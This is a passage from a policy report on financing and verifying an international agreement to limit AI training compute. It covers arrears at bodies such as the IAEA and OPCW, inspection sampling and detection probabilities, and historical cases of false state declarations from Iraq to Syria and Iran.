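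In AI verification, the late payer may also be the state with the most to hide. Fewer inspections lower the chance of catching a false declaration, and that state would know roughly when inspections would have to stop, because the date depends on its own payment. It could time a forbidden training run for that period. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to cut unannounced inspections last. They could also adopt a rule that a member's debt never reduces the number of visits to its own sites. This rule would cost nothing to adopt, but it would be harder to keep once the money had run out.

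### Whether findings change

None of these crises is known to have changed a finding. Russia's case is the best test, because the OPCW's attribution team continued to blame the armed forces of a Russian ally while Russia withheld money specifically over that work. But the test is limited, since the OPCW could do without Russia's money.

The IAEA's decision on Iran in September came less than a month after its cash was expected to run out. The decision is weak evidence about whether debtors can pressure the agency, because the United States has been Iran's leading accuser. A better test would be a finding against the United States or China while that country owed a quarter or a fifth of the agency's budget, but that has not happened.

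There is some evidence that unpaid contributions influence a verification body's tone. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports a speech Grossi gave at the Stimson Center in Washington in August 2026. He said he did not find it "illogical" for the United States to withhold or delay its UN contributions, given its doubts about how the UN was going, but he added that the dues were an obligation states should honour. Grossi was talking about the UN, not the IAEA, and he was a candidate for UN secretary-general, a post for which the United States can veto candidates. His ambition explains the remark at least as well as the IAEA's finances do.

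Pressure could also work without anyone altering a report. A director who is short of money chooses which inspections to postpone, and may postpone the one that would annoy the largest contributor. The Japan Times report describes pressure on the IAEA's finances as a traditional way for countries to sway its decisions, but it doesn't name a decision that they swayed. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing planned with completed inspections in each country in years when large members paid late, but verification bodies mostly keep that data confidential.

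### Taking away the vote

The standard penalty for arrears is losing the vote. The IAEA applies it to members more than two years behind, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Carlson and Tilemann call loss of the vote the only sanction against non-payment and think it has been enough to deter prolonged default.

They may be right about prolonged default, but the rule still lets a member owe a large sum without losing its vote. A owes €30 million a year, so it would lose its vote at a debt of €60 million. It could leave €25 million unpaid in the first year and then pay each later bill in December. Its debt would rise to €55 million every year and fall back to €25 million. A would never lose its vote, and the body would be short of cash for most of every year.

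The vote also matters less to a large state than to a small one. In an organisation with 52 equal members, A has one vote in 52, but it also has money, intelligence services and the ability to cut off other countries' chips. If a case goes to the Security Council, a permanent member can use its veto there whatever it owes the inspectorate. A small state has little besides its vote, and small states are more likely to be in arrears because they are poor. Losing the vote therefore does the most harm to the states that least deserve it, which an organisation that offers payment plans has at least partly recognised.

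Syria's case suggests that suspending a member's vote can be a weak sanction. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's vote because it had used chemical weapons, and by late November it had completed none of the steps they required. It got the vote back in July 2026, well after its government had fallen. The comparison with unpaid dues is rough, because a state accused of using nerve agents had far more to lose by cooperating than one asked for €30 million.

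Weighted votes would make the penalty stronger, since A would lose a quarter of all votes instead of one in 52. The body could also withhold something a debtor wants, such as detailed inspection results on its rivals. A would certainly notice if it stopped receiving reports on B's data centres. But A keeps the rules partly because it can see that B does, so withholding those reports could do more harm than the missing dues. Any sanction strong enough to hurt a large payer may also lead it to leave.

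### Interest, reserves and loans

Interest on late dues would at least make the debtor bear the cost. If A paid its €30 million eleven months late, interest at 5 per cent a year would come to about €1.4 million. A finance ministry might care about that, but a president who is angry with the organisation would not. A state that withholds its dues can also refuse to pay the interest. For poor members, interest would turn a temporary difficulty into a growing debt.

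A larger reserve would be a simpler remedy. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU (2026) supports the increase, with the details left for 2027. For 2026, one-twelfth would have been about €37 million. The United States owes more than €100 million a year, so the fund would cover about a third of that. It would help with ordinary late payments but would be too small for a year in which the largest contributor pays nothing.

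The OPCW's experience also suggests that a reserve used in normal years won't be full in a year when contributions fall unusually short. Its members set a target of €8–9 million for the reserve in 2026 and 2027, and in the same decision noted how much the organisation relied on it to cover gaps in cash.

The invented body would need a reserve of €30 million to last a whole year without A's money, and €60 million to last a year without A's and B's. Raising its current reserve of €10 million to €30 million would require a one-time extra payment of €20 million from the members, which is the cost of about 50 additional inspections. Governments that insist on zero growth dislike leaving that much money idle. A big reserve may also encourage late payment, because no single member's delay would seem to hurt anyone. If A paid nothing for two years running, the €30 million reserve would be gone by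 the start of the second.

Borrowing would avoid leaving money idle. If A paid at the end of December, the body could borrow €10 million at the start of November and another €10 million a month later. At 5 per cent, the interest would be about €125,000, much less than the cost of stopping work for two months. However, the loan is safe only if A is going to pay. If A has decided not to, the body ends the year with a debt of €20 million and the same shortfall in its income, and a sensible bank would ask about A before lending. Another government could lend instead, but it would then have influence over the body too.

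Other members could also cover the missing share, but Grossi doubted they would at the UN. He said the other leading contributors privately agreed with much of the American criticism, and that he didn't see any of them offering to pay in Washington's place.

### Returning money that never arrived

Until June 2026, the UN's financial rules made cash shortages worse by requiring it to credit unspent funds against members' later bills, even when the funds were unspent because members had never paid them. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) describes the rules as about 80 years old.

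Suppose the invented body has such a rule, and A fails to pay its €30 million, so the body spends only €90 million of its €120 million budget. Its books show €30 million unspent, which it must credit to all members in proportion to their dues. A receives €7.5 million of that credit despite having paid nothing. The next year's budget is again €120 million, but after the credits the members owe only €90 million. If A fails to pay again, the body receives only €67.5 million from the others. It has then lost almost half its income, although A's dues make up only a quarter of the budget.

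On 30 June the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN will return unspent funds only when they are backed by cash. The UN had ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid assessments, and arrears across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals exceeded $6.5 billion. Secretary-General António Guterres called the change critical for the organisation's immediate operations.

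Members had reason to want surpluses back, since an organisation that keeps them can build up money no one has voted for, and the new rule still returns real surpluses. The stronger criticism is that the change brings in no money. The day after the vote, Ramanathan was still saying that the UN had no cash beyond August. In late August Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to pay $725 million, less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion the UN said the United States owed, a sum the American government disputes.

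An AI verification body could write the cash rule into its financial regulations from the beginning. The rule would cost paying members nothing and would remove a reward for not paying.

### Paying in advance

Members could also pay several years' dues at once. If A paid €90 million on joining to cover three years, its next government could not disrupt the first three years of inspections by withholding dues. A would regain its leverage as the prepaid period ran out, and renewal would become a major political event, probably just as the body was reaching its first awkward findings. Many legislatures also approve spending one year at a time and would be reluctant to bind their successors.

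A standing deposit would last longer. Each member would deposit one year's dues when it joined, go on paying its yearly bill, and get the deposit back if it left in good standing. When a member was late, the body would draw on that member's own deposit. Member A would deposit €30 million, exactly what the body needs to keep working through a year in which A pays nothing. Unlike a common reserve, the deposit would not use punctual members' money to cover for a late one.

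The deposits would add up to €120 million, so every member would owe twice its normal dues in the first year. The body could let the poorest members pay in instalments or waive their deposits, since their lateness hardly affects its cash. A and B matter far more, and both could afford €30 million. Like any reserve, a deposit would protect the body for only one missed year unless the member refilled it, and a state that had stopped paying would not want to. The main advantage of a deposit is that states would pay it when they joined, while they still wanted the agreement and before inspectors had reported anything about them.

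## What a state's own declaration can prove

A state that pays late can disrupt inspections, and those inspections mostly test what states have reported about themselves. How much they can prove depends partly on how many the body can afford.

### What a declaration is for

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes what a declaration of AI hardware could contain. She models it on the list that a nuclear facility's operator draws up for the IAEA, which gives the type, quantity, location and form of all the nuclear material it holds. For a data centre, she suggests a confidential inventory of the chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

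An inventory gives inspectors a claim they can disprove. In the earlier example, inspectors discovered that 1,500 chips were missing only because they could compare their own count with the figure the state had declared. The inventory is also a baseline for later years. Once a self-report and a physical inspection have established how many chips are at a site, the cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose can show whether any leave.

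The duty to declare also gives legal significance to what a state omits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty applies safeguards to all nuclear material in all the peaceful activities of a state without nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). Keeping a secret store of such material is therefore normally a breach, even if the state never meant to build a bomb with it.

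An AI agreement could have the same effect if it required members to declare every site with more than, say, 1,000 AI chips. Anyone who found an undeclared building with 8,000 chips would then have proof of a violation. They would not need to show what the chips had computed, which might be impossible if the operator had erased the records. If members could choose which sites to declare, finding an undeclared one would not prove a violation.

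### One site missing from the list

Suppose the members of the invented body have accurately declared 200 data centres, but one member has another that is not on the list. Inspectors visit 74 of the 200 and find no discrepancies. They would find none even if they visited all 200, because checking the listed sites cannot show that the list is complete. The only forbidden training run in the world could be taking place at the unlisted site.

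Records at a declared site might contain a clue to a hidden data centre, such as a delivery of chips to an unknown address. But a government careful enough to hide one would probably keep such records away from the sites it opens to inspectors.

### How many inspections are enough

For the sites a state has declared, the body can calculate its detection probability, which is the chance that its inspection plan finds a violation of a given size (here, the number of sites with falsified entries). If inspectors visit n of the N declared sites, chosen at random, each falsified site has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping inspection. With 74 of 200 sites inspected, that chance is 63 per cent.

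If the state has falsified five entries, it gets away with it only if all five sites escape. The chance of that is about 0.63 multiplied by itself five times, or 10 per cent. The detection probability is therefore about

1 − (1 − n/N)^d = 1 − 0.63^5 = 90 per cent.

The formula is an approximation because inspectors do not visit the same site twice. The exact chance that all five escape is 126/200 × 125/199 × 124/198 × 123/197 × 122/196, or 9.6 per cent, so the formula slightly understates detection. The IAEA also uses an approximation, and Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that exact calculations would save the agency at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards.

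| | 74 inspections | 55 inspections | 37 inspections | 24 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 falsified site | 37% | 28% | 19% | 12% |
| 2 falsified sites | 60% | 47% | 34% | 23% |
| 5 falsified sites | 90% | 80% | 64% | 47% |
| 10 falsified sites | 99% | 96% | 87% | 72% |
| A site missing from the list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the body cuts its inspections by a quarter, from 74 to 55, a state with five falsified sites is twice as likely to escape detection. At €0.4 million each, the 19 cancelled inspections save €7.6 million, about 6 per cent of the budget. Ten years of a frozen budget and 3 per cent inflation would also reduce the number of inspections to 55.

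The detection probability falls faster as more inspections are cut. The first 19 lost inspections lower it by 10 percentage points, the next 18 by 16 points and the next 13 by 17 points. If the body had to save €20 million from inspections alone, it would have 24 inspections left, and a state with five falsified sites would be more likely than not to escape detection.

The detection probability also depends heavily on d, which the body must estimate. The IAEA bases its estimate on how many items a state would have to falsify to obtain a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. For AI, suppose a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips and an operator can hide the work of at most 2,000 at each site. The state must falsify its records at five sites. If the operator can hide the work of 5,000 chips per site, the state needs to falsify records at only two, and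 the detection probability with 74 inspections falls to 60 per cent. The body would need 137 inspections to restore it to 90 per cent.

Nobody yet knows how much computing an operator could hide from inspectors at a declared data centre, so the 90 per cent figure rests on a guess. Better instruments would help even without more inspections, because a state that can hide less at each site must falsify its declarations for more sites. For the same reason, spreading a forbidden run over many sites makes it easier to detect only if those sites are declared.

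### What a clean result means

Inspectors who visit 74 sites have a 90 per cent chance of finding something wrong if five sites were falsely declared. If they find nothing, the chance that the declaration is true is not necessarily 90 per cent. How far the result should reassure other governments depends on what they believed beforehand.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a member falsified its entries for five sites, and an 80 per cent chance that its declaration is correct. The observer should lower the estimated chance of falsification to about 5 per cent after 55 clean inspections, and to about 2 per cent after 74. But if the observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the member has an unlisted site, clean inspections of listed sites should not change that estimate, however many the body reports.

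### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that inspectors choose sites at random. If the body always visits the largest data centres, or follows a route the state can guess, the state can falsify its records elsewhere. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the same problem on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare dodgers often recognised the ticket inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. Visa applications and hotel bookings could give a data centre operator a similar warning.

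Inspectors can choose sites at random while giving some sites higher odds than others. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort into the places where cheating would be most profitable, although cheating will tend to concentrate there too. An AI body could inspect large data centres more often than small ones, provided each small one had a real chance of a visit.

The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a false entry when they visit the site. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training nuclear inspectors, distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it. If inspectors identify only half of the false entries they encounter, 74 inspections are no more effective than 37 perfect ones, and the detection probability for five falsified sites falls to 64 per cent. A body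 short of money therefore gains nothing by making twice as many visits if each is half as effective. Inspectors should identify nearly every false entry when they count chips, but they may do much worse when they look for a disguised training run in a register of computations.

The 90 per cent applies to a full year. If a state falsifies its records only during a three-month training run, and the evidence disappears afterwards, only 18 or 19 inspections take place in time, and the detection probability is about 38 per cent. Records that the operator could not alter would keep the evidence available for later inspections, but most of the technology for producing them still needs testing.

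### Reasons to report truthfully

The risk of inspection gives states some reason to be honest, and lighter penalties for admitting a breach can give them another. In the model in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), someone who has broken a rule reports it only if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for being found out multiplied by the probability of detection.

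If the invented body fines a state €50 million for a falsification that inspectors discover, and they discover 90 per cent of falsifications, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is €45 million. A state should therefore confess if the penalty for confessing is no higher than that. If budget cuts reduce the detection probability to 80 per cent, the expected penalty falls to €40 million, and a state that would have paid €45 million to confess now does better by keeping quiet. Fewer inspections can reduce honest reporting as well as detection.

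Kaplow and Shavell argue for such a discount mainly because it saves money, since the authority does not have to investigate people who have already confessed. For AI, the saving would probably be small, because a state could admit to hiding 1,000 chips to draw attention away from another 10,000. Kaplow and Shavell consider this problem in a version of their model with several offences, where the authority must keep examining people who admit to lesser ones. Suppose a state pays €5 million for confessing to the small breach and €45 million for confessing to the large one. If it confesses only to the small breach and inspectors discover the large one, it pays €50 million in total. The body would need an 89 per cent chance of uncovering the lie to make an honest confession worthwhile.

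Reducing the penalty for states that confess does little to reveal unlisted sites. If the body has no chance of finding such a site, the state expects no penalty for hiding it and has no reason to accept even a reduced one. An amnesty for sites declared by a certain date would at least remove the penalty for confessing. It would suit the first year of an agreement, when members may be unsure what they have to list.

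Kaplow and Shavell also give reasons why people fail to report when they should. The discount may be too small, they may underestimate the risk, or they may not know that they have broken a rule. A government could easily break an AI rule without knowing it, because it would depend on private operators, who might not know what their customers were computing.

The model assumes an authority that can collect penalties, but an international body usually cannot collect them from an unwilling state. Reputation and reciprocity may therefore matter more to governments than fines. A state whose declarations have always matched the inspectors' findings is more likely to be believed when it denies an accusation. A state will also find it hard to demand full declarations from its rivals while refusing to provide its own. These motives are stronger for a state that worries about its rivals' AI than for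 one that is confident of staying ahead.

### Reasons to stay silent

Some states will want to break the agreement secretly. Others may intend to comply but fear that an honest declaration would show rivals how they got ahead or, if they are behind, how weak they are.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this fear as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm and another may respond by arming too or by attacking. An agreement lets both avoid this, but only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information against the other than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

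Without the second condition, the two states in the model could always find an agreement, even if one of them could arm quickly and gain a great deal by it. They could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman conclude that distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare, since inspections can make up for distrust when states can safely accept them.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Iraq did have something to hide, because it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but the case still shows the danger of treating a refusal to cooperate as proof of a violation. An agreement may have to treat refusal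 as a breach of procedure, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but governments should be slower to conclude that the state is hiding a forbidden programme.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited large warships, which governments could count by spying. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they examined, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes their cases important, but three chosen settings can't show how often fear of exposure decides whether states reach an agreement.

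Coe and Vaynman point out that even a written declaration can reveal more than a state intended. A register of computations might show when an army's analysts were unusually busy, and an inventory of networking equipment might show how a company trains its models. By their reasoning, the danger is greater when a site holds other secrets and when the state is generally closed. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press would be fairly safe to declare, unless it also served an intelligence agency.

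This is harder for AI because the same chips serve civilian and military users. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a related dilemma in which states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Governments could put military computing in separate buildings, but they would then want to exclude those buildings from inspection, and each excluded building would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would prefer states to make declarations through technologies that protect confidential data. If these worked, inspectors could confirm a claim about a training run without seeing the model or the data.

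A state's willingness to accept scrutiny can also change with its domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. If so, states might agree on inspection rules for AI during a brief period of uncertainty and have to apply them long after it ends.

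### When cheating pays

An inspection game is a mathematical model of the choice between keeping a rule and breaking it when inspections catch only some violations. In Avenhaus's basic version, a state that complies gains and loses nothing. A state that cheats gains G if it escapes detection, but if inspectors catch it, it gains nothing and loses L. If the probability of detection is p, a state gains on average by cheating when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L.

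Suppose a secret training run would be worth €9 billion to a state. To deter it, the penalty must exceed €1 billion if the detection probability is 90 per cent, or €2.25 billion if the probability falls to 80 per cent. If the body cancelled 19 inspections to save €7.6 million, it would more than double the penalty governments must be ready to impose.

That version assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it gained. Inspectors can at least hope to have nuclear material removed, but a trained AI model is a file, and a state that surrenders the chips may already have copied it. If the state keeps its gain, it benefits from cheating whenever G is greater than p × L. To deter cheating, the penalty must then exceed €9 billion if detection is certain, €10 billion if the detection probability is 90 per cent, and €11.25 billion if it is 80 per cent.

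The timing of an inspection may therefore matter more than the yearly detection probability. If inspectors find the run before it ends and governments can stop it, the state loses most of the gain and a much smaller penalty is enough. If they find it after it ends, no realistic number of inspections can make up for a weak penalty.

In Avenhaus's model, the possibility of false alarms leads to some cheating. Inspections in the model sometimes lead to accusations against honest states, which harm both sides. If a state were certain to comply, the inspectors would therefore do better not to inspect, but without inspections the state would do better to cheat. The inspectors can prevent this cheating by announcing in advance how they will inspect, including how readily they will raise an alarm, as long as the state believes they will carry out the plan.

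An AI verification body could publish how many inspections it plans and how it chooses sites, while keeping the sites secret. But a state that knows the body will run out of money in October has little reason to expect inspections in November. A secure budget therefore helps deter violations even before the body spends it.

Deterrence can also be hard to defend to the people who pay for it. In 1997 Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspections. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. A verification body that deterred all cheating would likewise have no violations to show its members when it asked for money.

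### A member that nobody will punish

The penalty L depends on what other governments are willing to do, and they may do almost nothing against a powerful member. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations because it wants to preserve the agreement. This sweeping claim is more plausible for strong opponents, which can retaliate or leave the agreement, than for weaker states such as Iraq, which the United States has punished severely.

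More inspections can make up for a very small penalty, as long as detection still deprives the state of its gain. Suppose state A expects to lose only €90 million if it is caught attempting the €9 billion training run. To deter A, the detection probability must be just over 99 per cent, which takes about 121 inspections if A has to falsify five sites. The extra 47 inspections would cost about €19 million a year, a small sum for such an agreement. But if A can finish the run and keep the model, or hide the site altogether, those inspections will not deter it.

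Self-reporting would also fail without a penalty. If A faced a €90 million penalty and a 90 per cent chance of detection, it would pay at most €81 million to confess. With no penalty, it would have no reason to accept any cost for confessing, and its declaration would mainly show what it was willing to let others know. The declaration might still be accurate, because A wanted other states to be open or had no plan to cheat, but the inspection regime would have done little to make it accurate.

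A may still fear what its rivals would do. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the usual punishment for cheating is that the agreement ends and the other side can arm as well. That would be a serious threat to state B, which has 15 per cent of the compute, because A could build far more than B. It might matter little to A, which has 75 per cent, unless B could catch up or B's systems were dangerous to everyone. The agreement could therefore restrain B much more than A, and B would have reason to object to that before joining.

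Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment, such as Japan and the Netherlands, could have more influence over A than B has. Their governments could threaten to restrict exports if they were willing to bear the cost and risk A's retaliation.

Inspections of A would also have some value as a warning. If inspectors reported a forbidden run while it was under way, B and the others could protect their networks, suspend their own restrictions or try to persuade A to stop. A report a year later would give them far fewer choices. The body should therefore spend more on cameras and other continuous monitoring for a member that penalties cannot deter, even if that leaves less for yearly visits.

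## How accurate states' self-reports have been

A verification body can calculate how many sites to inspect, but it has to look at past cases to learn how often states file false reports and how outsiders find out. The best-known cases come from arms control. Researchers have measured error more exactly in whaling, economic statistics and atmospheric science, where they could sometimes compare a reported number with the true one.

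### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared the research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found the declared fuel where it should have been. They had no routine access to other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were studying ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, or to Tarmiya, where Iraq was building an enrichment plant it had never declared.

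After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes in full. In April 1991 Iraq replied that it had no material usable in nuclear weapons. In June inspectors photographed lorries carrying away large electromagnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work in July, and in September inspectors found documents on weapon design. After Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq revealed that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting. Iraq's declarations of that fuel had been largely correct for years, but it had left out almost all of its weapons work.

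Inspectors' measurements revealed an error in North Korea's first declaration, made in May 1992. The government said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors sampled the equipment and the waste. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then gives the date of the separation. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from it.

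The inspectors knew from chemical analysis within months that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but they could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Correcting the declaration would have required access to two undeclared waste sites, which probably held the answer. When the IAEA demanded access in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

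### South Africa

South Africa joined the same treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that autumn, including a stock of highly enriched uranium. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined. South Africa had included the uranium from those weapons in its declaration without disclosing what it had been used for.

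To check the declared amount of uranium, inspectors had to work out what an enrichment plant had produced over more than ten years. They used its operating records to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. The first calculations did not balance. After further work, the IAEA judged that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and it found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. The method has a margin of error, so the IAEA could not rule out that some uranium was missing.

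South Africa made this work possible by keeping detailed records and letting inspectors go anywhere they reasonably asked. Its openness had limits, since it had destroyed the weapons designs before the inspectors arrived. The main difference from Iraq and North Korea is that South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons, so it had little to lose from an accurate declaration, which helped it return to normal trade and diplomacy.

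### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria said it kept chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

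Since 2014, the OPCW's inspectors have identified 26 outstanding issues in Syria's declaration, and by March 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that nobody has verified, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syria's continued use of chemical weapons was also evidence that its declaration was incomplete. The OPCW's investigators found that Syria's air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after Syria had supposedly handed over its stock.

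Inspectors could therefore tell that the declaration was wrong, but they could not find the weapons while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled their movements. After that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let them into places they had never been able to visit. The OPCW now thinks that over 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. Between March 2025 and March 2026, its staff visited 20 of them, interviewed experts from the old programme and collected 19 samples, at least one of which contained a chemical warfare agent. They also took about 6,000 documents from the sites, and the new authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

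In August 2025, experts who had worked for Assad's government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities, who were cooperating with it, to keep the cylinders where they were, but the area was too dangerous for a visit until late January 2026. When inspectors arrived, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from gas cylinders.

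The larger discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 munitions like those fired at Eastern Ghouta in 2013. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "momentous discovery" in a briefing to the Security Council (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The new government has an interest in exposing its predecessor and has arrested 18 people over the programme, but it is not the only source of evidence, since OPCW inspectors also examined the weapons.

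In June 2026 Syria corrected the declaration, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that in early November a team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Shortly afterwards, a lack of money threatened the OPCW's work in Syria.

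Syria's 2013 chemical weapons declaration was useful because it led to the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that might otherwise have been used. But nobody can yet say what share of the programme it covered, and Syria did not produce a better declaration until nearly 13 years later, after a change of government.

### Iran after access stopped

Inspectors can also lose track of material that a state has declared accurately. When Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the other 8 kg from earlier operating records, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so the agency knew the size of the stock on that day to within a few kilograms.

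The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June, the IAEA could not give any information on the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile.

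The agency took the same position in its report of 13 November 2026. Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This means the agency can no longer determine whether Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium are unknown.

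Five days later Grossi told the agency's board that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of these stocks for about 18 months (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)). Continuity of knowledge is the agency's term for an unbroken record of where declared material is, kept through visits, cameras and seals. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

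Damage explains only part of inspectors' loss of access. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA counts 13 that were unaffected by the attacks of June 2025. Three of those are units of the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the only facility inspectors have been able to visit since the second round of attacks began. The agency gave notice of inspections at two of the other ten, a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran, but inspectors did not get in, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

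Iran says it cannot admit inspectors normally while the United States threatens further attacks. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accepts that cooperation has not improved, but complains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not name the attacks as the main cause. Iran also says that its enemies have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The agency did not order or support the attacks, but Iran's complaint resembles Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would help the United States remove him. A government that expects to be bombed after a report has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is hiding a weapons programme.

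Inspectors can learn little from a declaration they can't check, as one Iranian facility shows. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025, and the IAEA cancelled its first visit when the June attacks began. Iran later said the plant had been attacked. The IAEA cannot confirm this because it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. It has been using commercial satellite images to watch the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of its most enriched uranium. The images showed regular traffic early in 2026, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

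The old figures still have some value because inspectors can ask Iran to account for the 440.9 kg when they return. They have no comparable baseline for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because in February 2021 Iran ended access to the workshops that make them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group, quotes the agency as saying that it "will not be able to restore" its knowledge of how many Iran has produced. An interruption in inspections therefore does the least harm when inspectors have recently checked the whole stock and the state can't easily add to it in secret.

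### Biological reports that nobody verifies

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, members exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research, unusual disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. They agreed on the system in 1986 and extended it in 1991. No inspectorate checks the reports, and a member that sends nothing faces no penalty.

In 2011 about 70 of some 165 members, or roughly 42 per cent, sent a report. Participation rose to about half in the early 2020s. These figures don't measure the quality of the reports, since one that ticks "nothing to declare" counts as much as a detailed one.

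The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme ever known. The programme had tens of thousands of staff, many in institutes that officially did civilian research. Britain learned much of this from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the offensive work had continued until that year, but its account left out much of what defectors had described.

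Later evidence contradicted the Soviet government's explanation of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. At least 66 people died, and the government blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson and colleagues (1994) plotted where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow zone running downwind from a military laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. Contaminated meat would not explain this pattern. The researchers could do this work only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, 13 years after the outbreak.

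We cannot calculate an error rate for the yearly reports from such cases, and most of the reports may be accurate. Without checks, though, an honest report from a state with many laboratories looks the same as a careful lie, so the honest state gets little credit for its openness.

### Soviet whaling

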